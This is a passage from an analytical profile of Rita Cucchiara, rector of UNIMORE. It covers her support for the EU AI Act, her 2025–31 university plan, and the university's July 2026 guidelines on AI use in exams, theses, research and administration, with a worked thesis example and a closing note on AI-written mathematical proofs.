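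The signatories wanted the government to keep working for a final text with clear rules for generative models. They listed the models' faults, including undisclosed training data, bias, unpredictable errors and answers that are hard to explain. They also mentioned "existential risks for democracy, science and work", a phrase that doesn't refer to human extinction.

Their main argument was economic. A small company in Modena, for example, might sell a program for screening job applicants, built on a large American model. The company would have to show that its program is robust and transparent, but it couldn't inspect the model's training data or correct the model's faults. If the law put no duties on the model's maker, the small company would carry all the responsibility for something it doesn't control. "Upstream" rules on the few large developers would shift part of that burden to those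 able to deal with it. The signatories rejected voluntary codes of conduct as a substitute because nobody can penalise a company for breaking them.

This answers the complaint that regulation holds back European industry, at least for rules on model makers. By signing the letter, Cucchiara supported rules that are "lean but certain", but not any particular tests, thresholds or penalties, because the letter doesn't specify any.

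She supported the Act again at a debate in Trento on 24 May 2024. According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Il futuro dell'IA in Europa con AI Act* (2024), she said it was a serious guarantee for researchers and companies. The source paraphrases her and does not give her reasons.

Opponents also appeal to the interests of small companies. At a panel in the same year, which CINI's *AI Act* (2024) summarises, Guido Scorza of the privacy authority worried that the rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and push small ones into operating illegally. He also doubted that certification could keep up with how quickly products reach the market. Both arguments can be right. The company in Modena gains if the American developer has to document its model, but the company still has to pay for the checks on its own recruitment program, which the Act treats as high-risk.

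The wider dispute has focused on these high-risk duties. Casonato (2025), in *AI Act*, describes an open letter in which companies including Meta, Google, Siemens and Spotify criticised the Act as fragmented and uncertain. Casonato also reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for the high-risk rules to be suspended beyond their planned dates. When Casonato wrote, the bans and the rules for general-purpose AI (the Act's term for foundation models) already applied, so the Act included binding rules of the kind the scientists had wanted. The high-risk rules were due to follow in the summer of 2026 or 2027.

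Cucchiara's slides contain a partial reply to the companies. She wrote that AI needs regulation, but that many of its uses, above all in industry, are not high-risk. She advised caution with uses that involve privacy, sensitive data, vulnerable people or special fields such as defence. On this view, the Act should be little burden to a factory that uses AI to find cracked tiles. But an earlier slide lists the absence of unified regulation as one of three reasons for AI's sudden advance. If she is right, rules could slow development somewhat, and the case for them depends on whether they are worth the delay.

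## Rector since November 2025: university rules for AI and women in computing

Cucchiara narrowly won the rectorship in the run-off of 16 June 2025, with 565.3 votes to Tommaso Fabbri's 547.8, according to Unimore's *Elezione del Rettore dell'Università degli Studi di Modena e Reggio Emilia 2025-2031* (2025). The totals are fractional because ballots from some groups of voters count for less than one vote. The 1,597 ballots, cast by 89% of those entitled to vote, amounted to about 1,133 votes. Blank ballots made up 19.8 of these, slightly more than her lead of 17.4.

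She took over from Carlo Adolfo Porro at a ceremony on 31 October, for a six-year term. She didn't mention AI in the remarks from her speech that Unimore (2025) published, but she promised a "digitally minded" organisation.

### AI in her plan for the university

In her plan for 2025–31, *Innovare per tramandare* ("Innovating to Hand On"), Cucchiara treated AI mainly as a way to run the university better. She expected it to improve services for students and staff considerably, even on a small budget. The budget mattered because new enrolments and graduations had both fallen by 9% between 2020–21 and 2023–24, and the extra money from the recovery plan was running out. She also expected the university-age population to shrink by about 13% as early as 2027. Online universities' share of Italian students had grown from 2.6% in 2012 to 13.1% in 2023.

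She wanted the administration to use AI to analyse data and predictive models to help plan resources. Staff would be trained in AI, and one of her delegates would oversee AI and the digital transition. AI tools would also support new teaching methods in the classroom and, where appropriate, at a distance. Her research priorities included large-scale AI, linked to supercomputing and robotics, and she wanted to develop AI for health with local hospitals.

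The indicators she suggested would show whether the university had introduced these systems, but not whether they worked well. They include the share of digital procedures, the time procedures take and the share of staff with training. If an AI system handled student grant applications faster but got more of them wrong, the first two figures would still improve.

In a passage on ethical research, she made a promise that bears directly on her own field. She said she would analyse "dual use", which usually means research with both civilian and military applications, and prevent uses that harm people's dignity or security. This is a clearer commitment than anything in her group's early papers on surveillance. Reviewers doing this kind of analysis might have asked who else would download the Duke recordings before they went online. But she didn't say who would carry out the analysis or whether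 they could stop a project, and her suggested indicators for research cover matters such as publications, grants and rankings.

The question is relevant to her university because Italy's Military Academy is in Modena and her plan lists it among the university's partners. A programme from the Accademia Militare di Modena (2026) lists her for a twenty-minute lecture on 19 May 2026, at the second of two meetings on AI in civilian and military life. The themes included security and the ethical and social effects of AI, but the programme gives no title for her lecture. The listing is evidence of a working relationship with the academy, but it doesn't show her position on military AI. Her 2024 slides, in which she advised caution with AI in defence, are a better guide to her views.

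### What the plan offers women

Cucchiara's plan also covers gender equality. She listed the university's attention to it as a strength but acknowledged that considerable gaps remained. She proposed mentoring, leadership programmes and "empowerment" for women and minorities. She also wanted to strengthen the CUG, the equal-opportunities committee that Italian public bodies must have, and appoint delegates for inclusion and equal opportunities.

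She argued for these measures partly on the grounds that they would benefit the university. She described "female qualities", minorities and diversity as a resource for innovation, and wanted a variety of viewpoints to become a permanent part of how the university is governed. The appeal to female qualities is the weaker part of this argument, because a woman unfairly passed over by a selection committee has a good complaint whether or not she brings any distinctively female quality to the job. Cucchiara's plan also allows for that complaint, since equity is one of its five guiding principles.

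None of the measures is specific to computing. The plan gives only one figure on women, which is that they made up about 53% of university students worldwide in 2023. That figure covers all subjects, so a computer engineering course could still have very few women. Differences between subjects matter at UNIMORE, where science and engineering account for 41% of academics and 70% of research funds.

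Her suggested indicators are also rather indirect. They include the share of people in empowerment and mentoring schemes, and a score on the UN's goal for gender equality. A popular mentoring scheme could raise the first figure while the number of women teaching computer engineering stayed the same. A better test would be to count the women in each department at every stage, from first-year students to full professors.

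### The rules of July 2026

UNIMORE issued detailed rules for AI nine months into her term. Its *Linee guida per l’utilizzo di strumenti di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), dated 29 July, apply to students, teachers, researchers, administrative staff and outside collaborators. They also cover graduates who use the university's systems, for three years after their degree. Anyone who breaks them may face disciplinary action. The guidelines list no author, though Cucchiara has defended them in the press.

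Students may not use generative AI in exams or mid-term tests, or to write a final paper or thesis, unless the teacher or the responsible committee has explicitly authorised it beforehand. Students with disabilities or specific learning disorders can still use the tools the university already allows them. All students must declare in their written work whether they used AI, how much and for what purposes. Otherwise, the university encourages students to use AI to clarify ideas, brainstorm and test themselves, but warns that leaving all their studying to AI can weaken their ability to analyse and solve problems.

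Teachers must state in each course description which uses of AI they allow. They must also choose forms of assessment that reveal what a student understands, whatever tools the student has used. They may not let AI replace their own judgement when they mark exams, assess theses or award scholarships. Researchers may use AI to analyse data, review literature or improve their prose, but they must say so in the publication. They may not name an AI system as an author of a paper or patent.

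Administrative staff may prepare documents with AI but may not fully automate any procedure that has legal effects on people or evaluates them. For example, an official would have to make each decision on student grants. This protects students only if the official has time to disagree with the system's output.

The university also bans some kinds of AI system, largely in line with the AI Act. It forbids social scoring and biometric categorisation that infers sensitive traits. Nobody may use AI to recognise the emotions of students or staff, except for medical or safety purposes. There is no exception for research, so a computer vision laboratory would need further guidance before testing such a system on student volunteers.

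Automated monitoring of students during exams and AI systems for recruiting staff fall into the high-risk category. Teachers and offices can't adopt these systems on their own. The university must first assess their impact, and its governing bodies must approve them. People must also supervise them constantly.

The guidelines are confusing about automatic marking. One passage forbids AI that replaces human judgement in exams, but another lists marking that replaces the teacher among the high-risk systems the university could approve. The two are compatible only if the second passage refers to systems that mark under a teacher's supervision. UNIMORE plans to revise the guidelines periodically and could easily clear this up.

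### Google's tools for everyone

Along with the guidelines, UNIMORE distributed more than 30,000 licences for Google's Gemini Edu and NotebookLM, according to Sky TG24's *Modena, via libera dell'Ai per scrivere tesi di laurea* (2026). That is about one for each of the roughly 26,800 students and 3,200 academics, other researchers and administrative staff counted in Cucchiara's plan. Gemini is a general assistant, while NotebookLM works from a user's own notes and sources, which it can turn into summaries or concept maps. AI courses for the whole university were due to start in September.

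Under UNIMORE's contracts, suppliers may not train their general models on what its users enter, which is a good reason to prefer the approved tools to a free account elsewhere. But choosing a closed American product fits awkwardly with Cucchiara's case for AI sovereignty. In April, AImageLab described her vision of AI as rooted in open-source principles, and by August her university was giving everyone a Google product. Google still controls the model and can change the price when the contract ends.

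### Help with a thesis chapter

Suppose a master's student in engineering is writing a thesis chapter on wear in packaging machines. A local company has given her test results under a confidentiality agreement. She is writing in English, which she finds difficult, and wants a chatbot's help.

She needs her supervisor's permission before she starts. The guidelines don't require it in writing, but an email would be sensible in case anyone later asks what the supervisor agreed to. Her supervisor replies that she may use Gemini in the chapter only to correct her English.

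| What she wants to do | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Ask Gemini to explain a statistical test | Yes, the university encourages this kind of use |
| Ask Gemini to suggest outlines for the chapter | Unclear, because the university encourages brainstorming but restricts AI in writing a thesis |
| Have Gemini correct the English in her own paragraphs | Yes, because her supervisor agreed beforehand |
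| Have Gemini write the discussion of the results | No, because the permission doesn't cover it |
| Paste her unpublished chapter into a free chatbot | No, because unpublished research may go only into authorised systems |
| Paste the company's confidential results into Gemini | No, because the confidentiality agreement rules out any AI system |

She then has to check the corrections, because she is responsible for any mistakes Gemini introduces, such as changing "wear may cause this fault" to "wear causes this fault". In the thesis, she could state that she used Gemini only to correct the English in this chapter. If she had presented generated paragraphs as her own, the university would treat this as a false account of her contribution.

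It is less clear whether she must also declare the explanation of the statistical test. The guidelines' general disclosure rule covers only substantial use of AI, but the rule for students has no such threshold. Read literally, it could require students to list every question they asked a chatbot while preparing a thesis, and few would do that.

The supervisor would need the student's explicit permission before pasting the student's draft into an AI system for comments, because the guidelines protect work submitted for assessment.

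### A green light, with conditions

Some of the press presented the rules as a relaxation. Sky TG24 used the phrase "via libera", or green light, in its headline about writing theses with AI, as did Reggionline in *Via libera di Unimore all'uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale anche nelle tesi di laurea*. The headline of Tecnica della Scuola's *Linee guida per l’intelligenza artificiale* was neutral, mentioning only that universities were taking action.

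Sky TG24's article explains that students need permission to use AI and must declare it, but its headline wrongly implies that AI is allowed by default. A student who read only the headline and asked a chatbot to draft a chapter without permission would break the rules. The headline is partly right because a university-wide rule now lets supervisors allow AI openly. The effect will depend on how often supervisors give permission, and two students on the same course could get opposite answers.

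Cucchiara told the newspaper *Il Resto del Carlino* that the guidelines "do not liberalise" AI, but allow it when the teacher thinks it appropriate and consents, which accurately describes the text. Zazoom's *La rettrice Rita Cucchiara* (2026) excerpted the interview on 22 August.

One of the two reasons she gave for adopting them was that many Italian universities had already done something similar. Università di Parma's *Linee guida per l'utilizzo responsabile dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2025) date from April 2025, and Università di Pavia's *Linee Guida per l’utilizzo dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) from May 2026. Parma's cover only generative AI in teaching and research, while UNIMORE's also cover administration and other kinds of AI.

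Her other reason, which she put first, was that the European Commission had asked for such measures. The document's ban on emotion recognition and its courses on AI come from EU law, but UNIMORE itself chose the rule on whether students may use a chatbot for a thesis, which EU law doesn't settle.

The rule seems hard to enforce because supervisors often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a fluent chapter, and the guidelines don't prescribe a way to find out. A student who declares using AI may face awkward questions that a less honest student avoids. According to the newspaper's summary of the interview, Cucchiara thinks the university also has to trust its students when it comes to theses.

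When a degree is at stake, the duty to test understanding is a better safeguard than trust. Ten minutes of questions about why the engineering student chose her statistical test would probably reveal more than software that guesses who wrote a paragraph. UNIMORE has about 5,600 graduates a year, so ten extra minutes for each would take one examiner about 930 hours, or roughly an hour for each of its 983 academics. That seems manageable for theses, even with several examiners. Ordinary exams would require far more time because each student takes many of them.

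### "Statistical reconstruction"

The newspaper's headline attributes two broader claims to Cucchiara, that AI is "statistical reconstruction" and that not using it is anachronistic. "Statistical reconstruction" is a reasonable description of how a language model works. In training, a program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts the model to make the correct piece more likely. To answer a question, the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces, the program picks one, and the process repeats.

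This helps explain why a model can produce a convincing but false sentence. Users must therefore check the results, as UNIMORE's guidelines sensibly require. But it doesn't follow that a model can only reassemble what people have already written, and the excerpt from Cucchiara's interview doesn't suggest that she thinks so.

Recent mathematics shows why the distinction matters. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This problem in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s, and Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in "VP ≠ VNP", called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix using a number of additions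 and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. There was no known proof for a model to reconstruct. Both proofs come in versions that the proof checker Lean can verify, so their correctness doesn't depend on how a model chose each step.

Results like these will be awkward for rules that put all the responsibility on people. If a mathematician at UNIMORE obtained such a proof from a model, the guidelines would require the mathematician to disclose how the model was used but forbid naming it as an author. The mathematician alone would be responsible for the proof's correctness and originality. Lean can help check the correctness, but the original idea might have come entirely from the model.
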